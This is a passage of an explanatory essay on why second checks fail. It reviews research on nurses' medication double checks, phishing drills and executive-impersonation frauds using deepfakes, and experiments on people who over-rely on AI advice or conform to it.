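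The third was a simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), who planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug and watched 43 pairs of nurses. Among nurses who had to double-check, 33% caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who checked alone. For the wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%. However, the nurses who had to double-check were giving insulin and the others were giving a sedative, so some of the difference may come from the extra care that nurses take with insulin. Independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones. Koyama and colleagues add that the trial's observers saw junior nurses fail to correct a senior's mistake.

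In an older trial, Kruse and colleagues (1992) compared single and double checks over 129,234 doses of simple medicines on Australian wards for elderly patients. Nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, so it took about 1,160 double checks to prevent one recorded error. At the average of 6.4 minutes per double check in Westbrook's hospital, that would take about 124 hours. This figure is rough because it combines data from different kinds of ward, collected more than twenty years apart. Kruse's team also probably missed many errors, since they relied partly on voluntary reports.

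The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which advises on drug errors, replied to Koyama's review with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies are lacking but defended the judicious use of independent checks. This is reasonable, because we can learn little about independent checks from weak evidence that is mostly about primed ones, and a check that rarely prevents anything may still be worth having for a drug that can kill. Some researchers want hospitals to stop unnecessary double checks, and *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) is the protocol for an English feasibility study of getting them to do so.

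### The reasons staff give

Armitage (2008), in *Double checking medicines*, reviewed 991 reports of drug errors and interviewed 40 health professionals at a hospital in northern England. Thirty-four of the 40 talked at length about double checks and described them as inconsistent. Armitage sorted their explanations into deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* illustrates automatic processing with two people standing side by side, one reading out each item while the other nods.

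The error reports showed that mistakes had got past double checks, but the hospital's follow-up did not appear to look into how the checks had gone. Such reports can't show how often double checks fail, because a check that works may leave no report. *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals* found that staff kept quiet about mistakes caught in time, feared questioning seniors, and cut double checks short to save time.

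Lack of time is the best-supported explanation in Zhao's review. In a survey of 48 British children's nurses, 85% agreed that interruptions made double checks harder, 83% blamed staff shortages and a high workload, and 65% said a second nurse was sometimes unavailable. Westbrook's observations are consistent with this explanation, since the odds that nurses made a required check were about 50% higher at weekends, when wards may be quieter. But different nurses and doctors may also be on duty at weekends, so the pattern doesn't rule out a social cause.

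Deference to senior staff can prevent a check. Junior nurses at a New Zealand children's hospital told interviewers that they hesitated to ask seniors for a second check because they might annoy them or seem to question their expertise. In an Australian hospital, graduate nurses were less likely to double-check when senior nurses skipped the step. These were small groups talking about their own wards, so their accounts show that the motive exists but not how many checks are missed because of it.

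A before-and-after study at a neonatal intensive care unit in Malaysia shows how hard it can be to tell whether people skip second checks for lack of time or out of politeness. Researchers secretly watched nurses prepare drugs, then the unit gave the nurses feedback, lectures, posters and a standard procedure, but no extra staff to do the checks. A year after the first observations, several other steps had improved, but the share of doses for which a colleague checked the calculation had fallen from 79.3% to 4.7%. According to Zhao and colleagues, the main reasons were that no second nurse was free and that nurses were reluctant to interrupt busy colleagues. A nurse who doesn't want to interrupt may be sensibly considering her colleague's patients, or she may be avoiding an irritated reply.

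Halligan and colleagues mention earlier research in which nurses found a colleague's check reassuring because it made them feel less burdened by responsibility. This reassurance could be good for nurses, and perhaps indirectly for patients, but a nurse who feels less responsible for a dose may look at it less carefully.

### Clinical dangers and colleagues' conduct

A nurse who finds a mistake still has to speak up about it. *To err is human. To speak up?*, a news article by Murphy from the American Medical Association, describes a survey of about 900 American interns and residents by William Martinez and his colleagues. Respondents imagined two situations. In one, a clinician broke sterile procedure while inserting a tube into a patient's large vein. In the other, a clinician was absorbed in text messages while seeing new patients on the ward. Respondents said how likely they would be to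 speak up if the clinician was a nurse, an intern, a resident or an attending (a fully qualified senior doctor).

About nine in ten respondents said they would speak up to a nurse, intern or resident about the breach of sterile procedure, and about six in ten said they would speak up to an attending. The breach was the same in each case, so the difference must come from the offender's position. Some respondents might have assumed that an attending had a good reason, but seniority doesn't make the breach any safer, and Martinez attributes the difference to power and the reaction that residents expected. Hofling's questionnaire gives reason to suspect that even six in ten is too high.

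Only 9% were willing to speak up to an attending about the texting. Martinez suggests that people see such behaviour as deliberate and as a sign of character, so they expect a more hostile reply. This is plausible, but the contaminated tube also seems more dangerous, because it can give a patient an infection, while the texting doctor might miss nothing important. A better study would compare a technical slip with a lapse of conduct that puts the patient at equal risk.

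The residents were also more willing to speak if they thought it would change something. If a resident objects to the sterile procedure, the obvious remedy is to stop and start again with clean equipment. It is less clear what a resident can achieve by telling a senior doctor to pay attention.

This distinction matters for double checks because most of the checks Westbrook's team saw were primed. A nurse who says "that dose is too high" is pointing out a clinical danger, but one who says "please don't tell me the answer, I want to work it out myself" is commenting on how her colleague works, and the colleague may hear it as distrust. If nurses resemble the residents in the survey, they find it harder to ask for the chance to check independently than to report a problem they've found.

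### Working less when someone else is checking

Even a fearless nurse with plenty of time might check carelessly because she knows that a colleague is checking too. *Social loafing* means putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. To explain it, the psychologists Karau and Williams propose that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to affect a result they care about.

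Domeinski and colleagues (2007) found that people who believed they shared the job of monitoring an automated system checked it less than people working alone, and ran a higher risk of missing its failures. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that a second person may still be useful, because two people who each check somewhat less can together check more than one. The people working alone in Domeinski's experiment already checked nearly everything, which left little room for a pair to do better.

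Cymek and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment with 36 people, nearly all of them students. For 48 minutes, each participant worked in a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic and changing coolant while software diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to click on two readings. The researchers told half the participants that they were working alone, and told the others that the person at the next desk was monitoring the same software and that only the team's result would count.

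The software made 144 diagnoses. People working alone fully verified 112 on average, and people with a partner verified 85 each. Together, pairs covered 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one member verified. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137. Sharing the task therefore removed roughly half of the gain expected from a second person. Cymek and colleagues go further and say that loafing fully cancelled the gain, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. But the study had too few participants to rule out a gain.

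The software never made a mistake in that experiment, so it measured effort and not missed errors. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs together did no better than one person. When people in pairs expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs then found more failures. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had already found, with 46 participants, that the prospect of individual feedback reduced loafing. Nobody in these experiments had to contradict a boss, so deference can't explain the decline in checking. Individual feedback is itself a mild form of social pressure, since it works by making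 people expect that someone will look at their performance.

Double checks on a ward usually happen one after the other, so what the second person can see matters. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier pair of experiments on chemical quality control. Second inspectors who saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked much less, while those who saw no ratings did not reduce their effort. Another study found that people proofreading a document after a reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but not after an unreliable one. Checking less after a good colleague is partly sensible, because there is less to find, but the second person is there to catch that colleague's rare mistakes.

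Cymek then tested inspections modelled on breast cancer screening, with about 20 people working alone and 40 working in pairs in each of two experiments. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither slacked off. When the marks were visible, the second inspectors spent less time searching than the first, but found as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, the pairs found more targets than people working alone. Seeing a colleague's answer can therefore save effort and remove some mistakes, and a second check can still be useful when the second inspector loafs.

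A robot may have a similar effect to a human partner. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received pictures on which an industrial robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects. In fact, the researchers had added the marks. They made the marks perfect for the first three-quarters of the task, then left five defects unmarked. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, and students working alone found 4.2.

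Both groups searched for about the same time and uncovered about the same area of each picture. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the boards but thought less hard about what they saw. The researchers report a significant difference, but their test statistic (Z = −1.83) means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time, so the finding needs repeating.

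It is also unclear whether this was social loafing. The students with the robot had watched it mark 72 defects without an error, and automation complacency would predict less attention after that even if they thought of it as a tool and not a teammate. They also felt as responsible for the task as the students who worked alone. The robot still helped a great deal overall. If the students left its correct marks in place, they and the robot together found about 98% of all defects, compared with about 80% for students working alone.

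### Telling haste, loafing and deference apart

Laboratory experiments show that loafing can occur without a boss, and the interviews suggest that haste and deference are common on wards. It is much harder to tell whether loafing, haste or deference produced the primed checks that Westbrook's observers saw. A nurse in a hurry might announce the dose to save time. Her colleague might accept it because she trusts the first nurse, because she assumes that one careful person is enough, or because she doesn't want an argument. An observer who sees one nurse speak and the other nod can't tell these reasons apart.

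Even close observation of an error can leave it unclear whether the people checking failed to notice it or one of them had a doubt and let it go. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 mistakes that teams had made before the double check and could still have caught. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not identify the error.

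Asking people also has limits. The students in the robot experiment strongly agreed that they had put in a lot of effort. Those who worked with the robot rated their effort about as highly as those who worked alone did, although they found fewer of the defects. If people don't notice themselves loafing, interviews will understate it. Interviews may also overstate lack of time as a reason, since "we were short-staffed" is more comfortable to tell a researcher than "I wasn't paying attention" or "I was afraid of her".

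A hospital could learn more by comparing pairs of nurses. If haste is the problem, checks should get worse on busy shifts, whoever is involved. If deference is the problem, juniors should catch fewer of a senior's mistakes than seniors catch of a junior's, even on quiet shifts. Loafing could also produce this difference between juniors and seniors, because people check less carefully after a colleague they think is reliable, and senior nurses usually have that reputation. Koyama and colleagues point out that the checker nearly always knows whose work she is checking, so a hospital can't easily remove the effect of reputation by hiding the name.

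A study could ask the second nurse to write down her own dose before she hears the first nurse's answer, and to give the slip to a researcher instead of her colleague. If she wrote the right dose and then approved the wrong one, she did the check but gave way afterwards, either out of fear or because she decided that her colleague must know better. If she left the slip blank or miscalculated the dose, the problem arose before she had to agree or disagree with her colleague, so a kinder senior nurse would not have prevented it.

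## Phishing drills and frauds that impersonate a boss

Many companies already test their staff with planted mistakes, though they usually think of it as computer security. *Phishing* means sending a deceptive message to get someone to reveal a password, open a harmful file or pay money. In a *phishing drill*, an employer or consultant sends staff a harmless imitation and records what they do. The fake message is a seeded error that arrives among real emails on a normal working day, so employees are less likely than trainees in a hospital simulation to act as if someone were watching.

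Suppose the insurance company's claims handler gets an email that seems to come from his manager and asks him to approve an attached payment before noon. He can check it by comparing the sender's address with his manager's real one or by phoning her. He can also report it to the security team, comply or ignore it. If the email is a drill, its link carries a code unique to him, so the tester can tell whether he clicked. The tester can usually also tell from an invisible image whether he opened the message, and a fake login page can record whether he typed anything.

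An employee who reports a phishing email has both noticed the problem and raised it. A click is harder to interpret, because the employee may have noticed nothing, or may have had doubts and obeyed anyway. An employee who does nothing may have recognised the fraud and deleted the email, or may just be behind on reading email.

### Whether authority gets more clicks

Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, studied nine simulated *spear phishing* emails sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. Fraudsters tailor spear phishing emails to a particular person or organisation. The researchers rated each email for signs of authority and urgency, and found that employees were more likely to click when an email had signs of authority.

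The study covered 62,000 employees but only nine emails. If the authoritative emails also happened to concern matters that staff were expecting to hear about, that could have produced the same click counts. Testing another ninety emails might separate the two explanations, which adding more employees would not do. Click counts also don't show what people were thinking, so Williams and colleagues held six focus groups at a second organisation to explore how the working environment affects susceptibility to phishing.

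In *Spotlight on Phishing*, Quinkert, Degeling and Holz (2021) analysed 429,418 drill emails that a consultancy had sent to the staff of 77 clients. The consultancy used seven psychological lures, usually several in one email.

| Lure | Emails sent | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for help | 64,288 | 15.2% |
| Pressure, such as a short deadline | 178,946 | 14.3% |
| Authority, such as posing as a superior | 38,616 | 14.1% |
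| Curiosity | 203,790 | 13.8% |
| Trust, such as posing as someone familiar | 280,773 | 9.2% |
| Flattery | 148,645 | 9.2% |
| Financial gain | 35,536 | 7.3% |
| All emails | 429,418 | 13.9% |

In Quinkert and colleagues' study, employees clicked on 14.1% of the emails that used authority and 13.9% of those that didn't, and requests for help had a higher click rate than either. These totals don't support the study's conclusion that authority was the most successful lure. The case for authority depends on emails that combined several lures. The most successful combination was authority with pressure, curiosity and trust, and employees clicked on 34% of those emails.

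Authority's contribution to that 34% is hard to isolate because none of the 20 combinations in the analysis used authority alone, and 81% of the emails that used it also put the recipient under pressure. The most successful emails looked like internal business, such as an updated emergency plan, which a conscientious employee might open no matter who sent it. The Bochum data are therefore compatible with authority having a large effect in the right company email, but they are a poor basis for ranking it first.

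### How much the message and the workplace matter

A message from a boss usually concerns the recipient's job, so researchers need a way to separate the effect of the sender's rank from the effect of the message's relevance. The Phish Scale, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, at least measures relevance. It rates an email as harder to detect if it has few warning signs, such as spelling mistakes or an odd link, and if its subject fits the recipient's normal work.

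Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, used the scale at an American financial technology company. Each of 12,511 employees received one of 19 emails, chosen at random. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. Although the click rate more than doubled from easy to hard, difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation in who clicked, because most people ignored even the hard emails.

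Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues (2025), in *Different Seas, Different Phishes*, found a less consistent pattern in 68,742 emails to 36 organisations, most of them in German-speaking countries. The click rates were 8% for the least difficult emails, 9% and 7% for the two middle levels, and 11% for the most difficult. Click rates varied more by topic and industry. Employees clicked on 12% of emails about a limited offer or event but only 3% of those warning that an account had been compromised. The rate was 7% in manufacturing and construction, and 13% in knowledge-based services.

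The two results can be reconciled. Rozema and Davis assigned emails at random within one company, so their estimate of the effect of difficulty is the more trustworthy for that company. The organisations in the other study received different emails, so a hard email may have gone to an unusually careful workforce. But Braun and colleagues are right to warn against generalising from one or two employers, because the gap they found between sectors is many times larger than the gap between authority and other lures in the Bochum totals.

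Braun and colleagues also found that finance and administration staff clicked on 7% of emails, compared with 14% in sales and marketing. This is mildly reassuring, because finance and administration staff are the people a fraudster posing as the boss would most like to reach. But the comparison is based on only 47 clicks in one group and 77 in the other, and nobody had asked the finance staff to make an urgent payment for the chief executive.

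### Why training has so little effect

If employees clicked because they didn't know what a fraudulent email looks like, training should help. In the Bochum data, the click rate fell from 19.1% in the first few weeks of a campaign to 10.6% afterwards. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and staff may have learned only to recognise the consultancy's emails.

Rozema and Davis randomly assigned employees to a video lecture, a lecture with interactive exercises, or no training until after the drill. The trained employees clicked slightly more often than the untrained ones (10.5% against 9.8%) and reported slightly more often (9.7% against 8.9%), but chance could easily explain both differences. The untrained group had only 462 people, so the true effect on clicks could be anything from a fall of about two percentage points to a rise of about three and a half. Even a two-point fall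 would be a modest benefit for a course that everyone has to take.

Training seemed to help with the hardest emails. However, the same vendor produced both the lessons and the test emails, so employees may have learned to spot that vendor's tricks.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) found that training could do harm, in an experiment that followed 14,773 employees of a large logistics, finance, transport and IT company for 15 months. When employees in one half of the group fell for a drill, they saw a web page explaining their mistake, which they could read or close. That half went on to take 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, while the other half took 2,155. Of the employees who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails, an answer that resembles social loafing.

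In a later experiment with 4,554 employees, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*) compared teaching employees about phishing with reminding them of the danger. Some employees who failed a drill got training material, and others got a simple warning about possible consequences. The warning worked at least as well. Few employees read the training material, and even those who failed the most drills told interviewers that it contained little they didn't know. The researchers conclude that phishing succeeds mainly because people aren't paying attention, rather than because they don't know about it, and that drills help by reminding them to be careful.

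This makes click rates a poor measure of deference, because an employee who clicks without paying attention isn't submitting to anyone. The Bochum timings also suggest inattention. Where the consultancy had logged both the opening of an email and the click, about 71% of the clicks came within five minutes of opening, and those took little more than a minute on average. An employee who agonised over whether to defy his manager would probably take longer, though a frightened one might also click at once.

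### Reporting without a confrontation

A claims handler who suspects an email from his manager may not want to call her and ask whether she sent it. A reporting button lets him report the email to the security team instead. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun gave about 21,000 employees such a button in their email program and found that they kept using it throughout the 15-month study. About 10% of the reports of drill emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

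The reports were also fairly accurate. Of the emails staff reported, 68% were malicious, and 79% were either malicious or spam. Software sorted most of them, and the IT department had to examine only about 1.5 a day. Reports from the last five months would have helped the company detect 252 real phishing campaigns.

A company doesn't need everyone to be vigilant if the same email goes to many people. Let *r* be the probability that one recipient reports a message. If *n* people receive it and decide independently, the probability that at least one reports it is

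1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

At the American company, 9.6% of employees reported the drill. At that rate, a message to 100 people would almost certainly produce at least one report, and a message to ten would produce one about 64% of the time, compared with 9.6% for a message to one person. Fraudsters who pose as the boss often write to a single employee, who may be the only person able to stop the payment. Similarly, an employee who reviews an AI system's letters alone may be the only person able to stop a faulty one.

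How soon someone reports a phishing email also matters. Rozema and Davis divided their drills by email and training group and found that somebody reported the message before anyone clicked in 36% to 55% of cases. In the rest, a real attacker would have had time to act before anyone reported the email.

Thanking people for good reports may encourage more of them. In the 2022 experiment, employees who heard that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more than other employees who used the button. The comparison is imperfect because only employees who had already spotted a malicious email could get this feedback, so that group probably included more people who were good at spotting them. Offering a reward did not improve behaviour in the 2024 experiment.

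The button spares employees the unpleasantness of challenging the sender in person, which is one reason for silence. But the 2022 experiment compared types of feedback, not ranks of sender, so we can't tell from it whether employees were slower to report a message that bore a superior's name. Employees may also fear trouble over their own mistakes. Only 6% of those who took a dangerous action and saw no training page reported the email immediately afterwards. Most of the others probably hadn't realised what they had done, but some may have realised and kept quiet. Lain, Jost and colleagues point out that staff can have a general fear of repercussions from management even where no policy threatens them.

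### The phone call that drills don't count

A drill can fail to identify the most careful employees. If the claims handler phones his manager, learns that she sent nothing and deletes the email, the computer records neither a click nor a report, just as it would for a colleague who never opened the email. Rozema and Davis acknowledge a similar problem with employees who alert the IT helpdesk instead of pressing the report button. At least 80% of the employees in their study neither clicked nor reported, and nobody knows how many of them had checked with someone.

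Click counts are also an imperfect measure. Security software sometimes opens links automatically to inspect them, and the drill may record this as a click by the employee. Many people who do click go no further. In the drills by Braun and colleagues that led to a login page, 43% of those who clicked submitted data, so more than half stopped at the point where real harm would have begun. Some of them may have become suspicious only when they saw the page.

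A drill to measure deference would send employees the same plausible request, made to look as if it came from either their manager or a colleague of equal rank, chosen at random. The real managers and colleagues would know about the drill and record who phoned to check. If employees phoned their colleagues but not their managers, that would be much better evidence of an authority gradient than a high click rate.

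### Frauds in which the boss was fake

Real frauds involve pressure and money, which drills leave out. In January 2024, the engineering firm Arup fell victim to one of Hong Kong's largest frauds. CNN reported the following month that a finance worker had paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The worker was reportedly suspicious at first but dropped those doubts during the call, where the worker's apparent superiors were *deepfakes*, convincing AI-generated imitations of real people.

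*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) sorts the cues that make such frauds credible into five categories: imitation of a face or voice, institutional cues such as executive titles, contextual details such as a project's codename, social proof such as fake participants in a group call, and false evidence of where a message came from. It finds that the Hong Kong fraudsters used all five at once.

The worker in the Arup case may have been persuaded rather than intimidated, although people often cite the case as an example of obedience. Seeing several familiar faces would once have been a sensible way to check a suspicious message. Everyone else on the call also appeared to accept the request, which put the worker in much the same position as Asch's students. In terms of the formula, the worker noticed a problem but then stopped believing in it, and so had no objection to raise.

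Criminals can exploit a superior's rank without imitating a face or voice. *An application of cyberpsychology in business email compromise* (2020) analyses a case in which criminals stole a chief financial officer's email password and got the finance department to process fake invoices. An employee who checked the sender's address would have seen the officer's real one. The paper suggests that finance staff would be unlikely to doubt an invoice from someone so senior. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the outcome, and the staff may have approved the invoices because they looked like all the others.

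In 2019, the head of a British energy company took a call from a fraudster using a cloned voice, which he believed was that of his boss at the German parent company. He recognised the slight German accent and the melody of the voice, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Nautilus, and transferred about €220,000. *Zero-Shot Visual Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes further calls, in which the fraudster told a false story about a reimbursement and tried to get another payment. The victim refused to pay a second time.

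This time the British executive became suspicious. According to Shemmus' *Is the Boss's Voice Real?*, he put the transaction on hold and rang the German chief executive on his known office number. The chief executive knew nothing about the earlier calls. The British executive's check stopped the second payment, but the first had already gone to Mexico and on to other accounts.

The voice and the supposed rank were the same both times, yet the executive was willing to check the second request. This suggests that he paid the first because he believed it, not because he was too afraid to ask. But he ran a company himself, and a junior accountant with the same suspicion might have been less willing to ring the parent company's chief executive. A single case can't show how often that happens. Frauds also tend to become known when the money has gone, so the known cases leave out many employees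 who caught a fraud by checking.

### When asking for proof is informative

Ringing back on a known number is standard advice, and it works even against a perfect imitation because the call reaches the real person. *Scammers now using deepfake audio to impersonate CEOs in fraud attempts* (The Star, 2020) reported that the security company Nisos gave this advice after an employee at a technology firm received a fake voicemail from the chief executive about an "urgent business deal".

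*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes an invented call in which a fake chief executive demands a confidential transfer before the end of the day and dodges the employee's attempt to verify it. The paper treats this evasion as a warning sign because a real chief executive would not ordinarily resist confirmation through the usual channels.

Resisting verification is stronger evidence of fraud when real bosses rarely do it. Suppose that one in ten urgent, secret payment requests is fraudulent and that impostors resist verification 90% of the time (these numbers are invented). If real bosses resist only 5% of the time, a request from someone who resists has about a 67% chance of being fraudulent. If real bosses resist 60% of the time, the chance is only about 14%. A manager who snaps at people for checking therefore discourages them from asking and also makes an impostor's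 anger seem normal.

### Experiments with cloned voices

Employees can't avoid that awkward phone call by listening for a fake voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which three seconds of recorded speech were enough to produce an 85% match to the speaker's voice. Nautilus describes research by Kimberly Mai of University College London in which fake speech fooled people more than a quarter of the time, even though they knew they might be hearing a fake.

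Recent experiments have mostly tested whether people recognise or trust a cloned voice, and provide little evidence about managers. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested whether 22 people could distinguish AI voices from human ones in scam calls. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers cloned the voices of relatives and friends and made the calls appear to come from their real numbers. The 14 participants, in seven pairs, found the combination highly persuasive, particularly when the caller invented a family emergency. They saw no immediate defence except a codeword agreed in advance.

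Love and worry can make people act quickly when a relative seems to be calling, but a relative usually has no authority over their job. To measure what a manager's authority adds, researchers would have to clone a manager's voice, with consent, and compare its effect with that of the cloned voice of a colleague whom the employee knows equally well. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) came closer to an office setting by having AI callers try to extract staff details and a secretary's password. But the company data were fictitious, and participants had no real employer to protect or boss who might be annoyed if they hung up.

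## Experiments in which one person checks an AI's output

Researchers have measured how many errors reviewers let through when there is no frightening boss, which a company needs to know before it can work out how much harm such a boss does. In these experiments, people receive an AI system's output, some of it wrong, and make the final decision themselves. They don't have to speak up to a superior and hope that she listens, so an error gets through only if they miss it, or notice it and leave it in place. Many errors still get through, and some researchers have begun to ask whether people find it uncomfortable to contradict a machine.

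### Complacency and automation bias

The standard explanation for failures to check predates today's AI. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier research and concluded that automation complacency and automation bias both depend on how people divide their attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling well. Both experts and novices do this, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent it. Much of their evidence came from aviation, but later experimenters found similar errors in medicine.

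In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), David Lyell, Enrico Coiera and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs for imaginary patients. Correct warnings from the prescribing software helped the students avoid errors. But when the software failed to warn of a real problem, students missed it more often than they did with no warning system. They also acted on more than half of the false alarms. Lyell and colleagues made some cases more complicated and interrupted the students during others, but neither change affected how much the students over-relied on the software. This is some evidence against explaining over-reliance by competing demands for attention, although a real ward may be much more distracting than a simulated one.

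In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious breast X-rays looked, using standard categories. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
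|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience seems to have helped, though five people are too few to say how much. Even the most experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and they had no senior colleague to defer to.

### How to tell why someone followed the machine

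A radiologist may accept an AI's wrong suggestion for the same reasons as the insurer's claims handler: inattention, trust that the AI is right (informational influence) or discomfort at contradicting it (normative pressure).

| Cause | What she would answer in private | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | The machine's answer, until she looks again | Fewer distractions, or a reason to look |
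| Trust | The machine's answer, which she believes | Evidence that the machine makes mistakes |
| Discomfort | The right answer | A way to disagree without anyone knowing |

Researchers can narrow down the causes by using very easy tasks, because trusting the machine over one's own eyes is then harder to justify. Take a question with two possible answers. Let *p* be the probability that the reviewer would answer it correctly alone and *m* the probability that the machine is correct, and assume that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the reviewer is

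*p* × (1 − *m*) / [*p* × (1 − *m*) + *m* × (1 − *p*)].

Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time. When it disagrees with a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, the reviewer has only about a 21% chance of being right, so he should usually defer unless he can look again. If the task is so easy that he is right 99% of the time, his chance rises to about 92%, and deferring would make his work worse. But if the system is right 99.9% of the time, the chance for that 99% reviewer falls to about 9%. A very accurate AI system therefore gives even a good reviewer reason to doubt himself, unless he has evidence the system lacked.

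In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified pictures by their mix of dark and light cells. An AI system gave wrong advice about one type of picture, those with a 40 to 60 mix. People who had the AI's help made mistakes on those pictures and almost none on the others, and they kept making the same mistakes after the help stopped. Discomfort about contradicting the AI can't easily explain the later mistakes, because there was no longer any advice to contradict. It seems more likely that these participants had learned a wrong rule from the AI.

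*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes a similar experiment. Afterwards, 81.6% of the participants who had received no warning said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, and they estimated on average that about a fifth of its recommendations were wrong. Among participants who had been warned, 93% said they had noticed errors. So most participants knew the AI could make mistakes, though someone who knows this can still miss a particular one.

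People who followed more of the bad advice also tended to find the AI more helpful and to trust medical AI more. These correlations are moderate, and people may call an AI helpful to justify having relied on it. But the correlations fit trust better than discomfort as the reason people followed the advice, since someone who goes along with advice they know is wrong has little reason to call it helpful.

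### Whether people find it uncomfortable to disagree with an AI system

*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) makes the most direct case that machines exert normative pressure. Its experiments resemble Asch's, with an AI system in place of the coached students. In four studies, 1,445 crowd-workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) sorted images into categories. The task was simple enough to do perfectly without help, yet a substantial share of the workers followed the AI's recommendation when it was wrong.

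*Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), an earlier conference version, covered three studies in which 1,085 crowd-workers followed an algorithm's wrong recommendations in between 8.8% and 26.5% of tasks. This is lower than the 36.8% in Asch's experiments, but Asch's students faced a roomful of people. The crowd-workers were also more likely to follow a wrong recommendation from an algorithm than the same one from a human.

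Liel and Zalmanson asked the workers how uncomfortable they felt about disagreeing with the AI, and found that this discomfort statistically accounted for part of the conformity. This is evidence that inattention wasn't the whole cause, because workers who never noticed a disagreement wouldn't feel uncomfortable about it. It is weaker evidence that the discomfort was social, because people also feel uncomfortable when they doubt their own judgment. The researchers also didn't assign discomfort at random, so a third factor, such as low confidence, could have produced both the discomfort and the conformity.

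Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions would have a large effect on real people. This counts against sincere trust as the explanation, because someone who believes the machine is more accurate than he is should rely on it more when a mistake would be serious. The result doesn't separate the other two explanations, because a worker who thinks the decision matters may look more carefully and may also be more willing to bear some discomfort.

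Liel and Zalmanson argue that people mind contradicting software, even though it can't be offended, because they see algorithms as having legitimacy within a workplace or other social setting. Crowd-workers have a practical reason to see them this way, since the person who posts a task can often reject the work and refuse to pay. A worker may therefore take the AI's recommendation as a hint about which answer the client wants. If so, the pressure comes from the client, through the AI. The claims handler in the insurer's office could reason in the same way about a system his manager chose, even when the manager is absent.

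*Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams* (Zhong, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, compared the influence of human and AI team members. Humans and AI had about the same informational influence, but normative pressure was stronger in human teams. This is consistent with Liel and Zalmanson, because pressure from an AI can exist even if it is weaker than pressure from people. But it suggests that an experiment with an AI adviser will underestimate how uncomfortable it is to contradict a group of colleagues.

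It is harder to explain why the workers in Liel and Zalmanson's study followed algorithms more than they followed other people. Those people may have had less influence because they were unseen strangers, who can't make disagreement unpleasant as a colleague can and don't have an algorithm's reputation for accuracy. The students in Asch's experiments also hardly ever gave in when only one person disagreed with them.

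Zhong also ran two experiments on authority. In the first, describing an adviser as having formal authority made no significant difference to people's decisions, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. In the second, the authority figure could decide whether to punish the participant. This made decisions worse, and AI and human authorities had a similar effect. People in an experiment can ignore a job title that has no consequences for them, whereas Hofling's nurses knew that doctors could become seriously annoyed. An AI system that only drafts letters can't punish anyone, but one that also rates the staff who review its drafts might be about as intimidating as a manager.

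Other researchers disagree about how far these social reactions go. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews evidence that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, and that normative pressure from robots is generally weaker than informational influence but can increase when the robots look or act more human. It also cites a study in which people did not take agreement among several AI systems as a sign of reliability. They may have been right, since systems with similar training can make the same mistakes.

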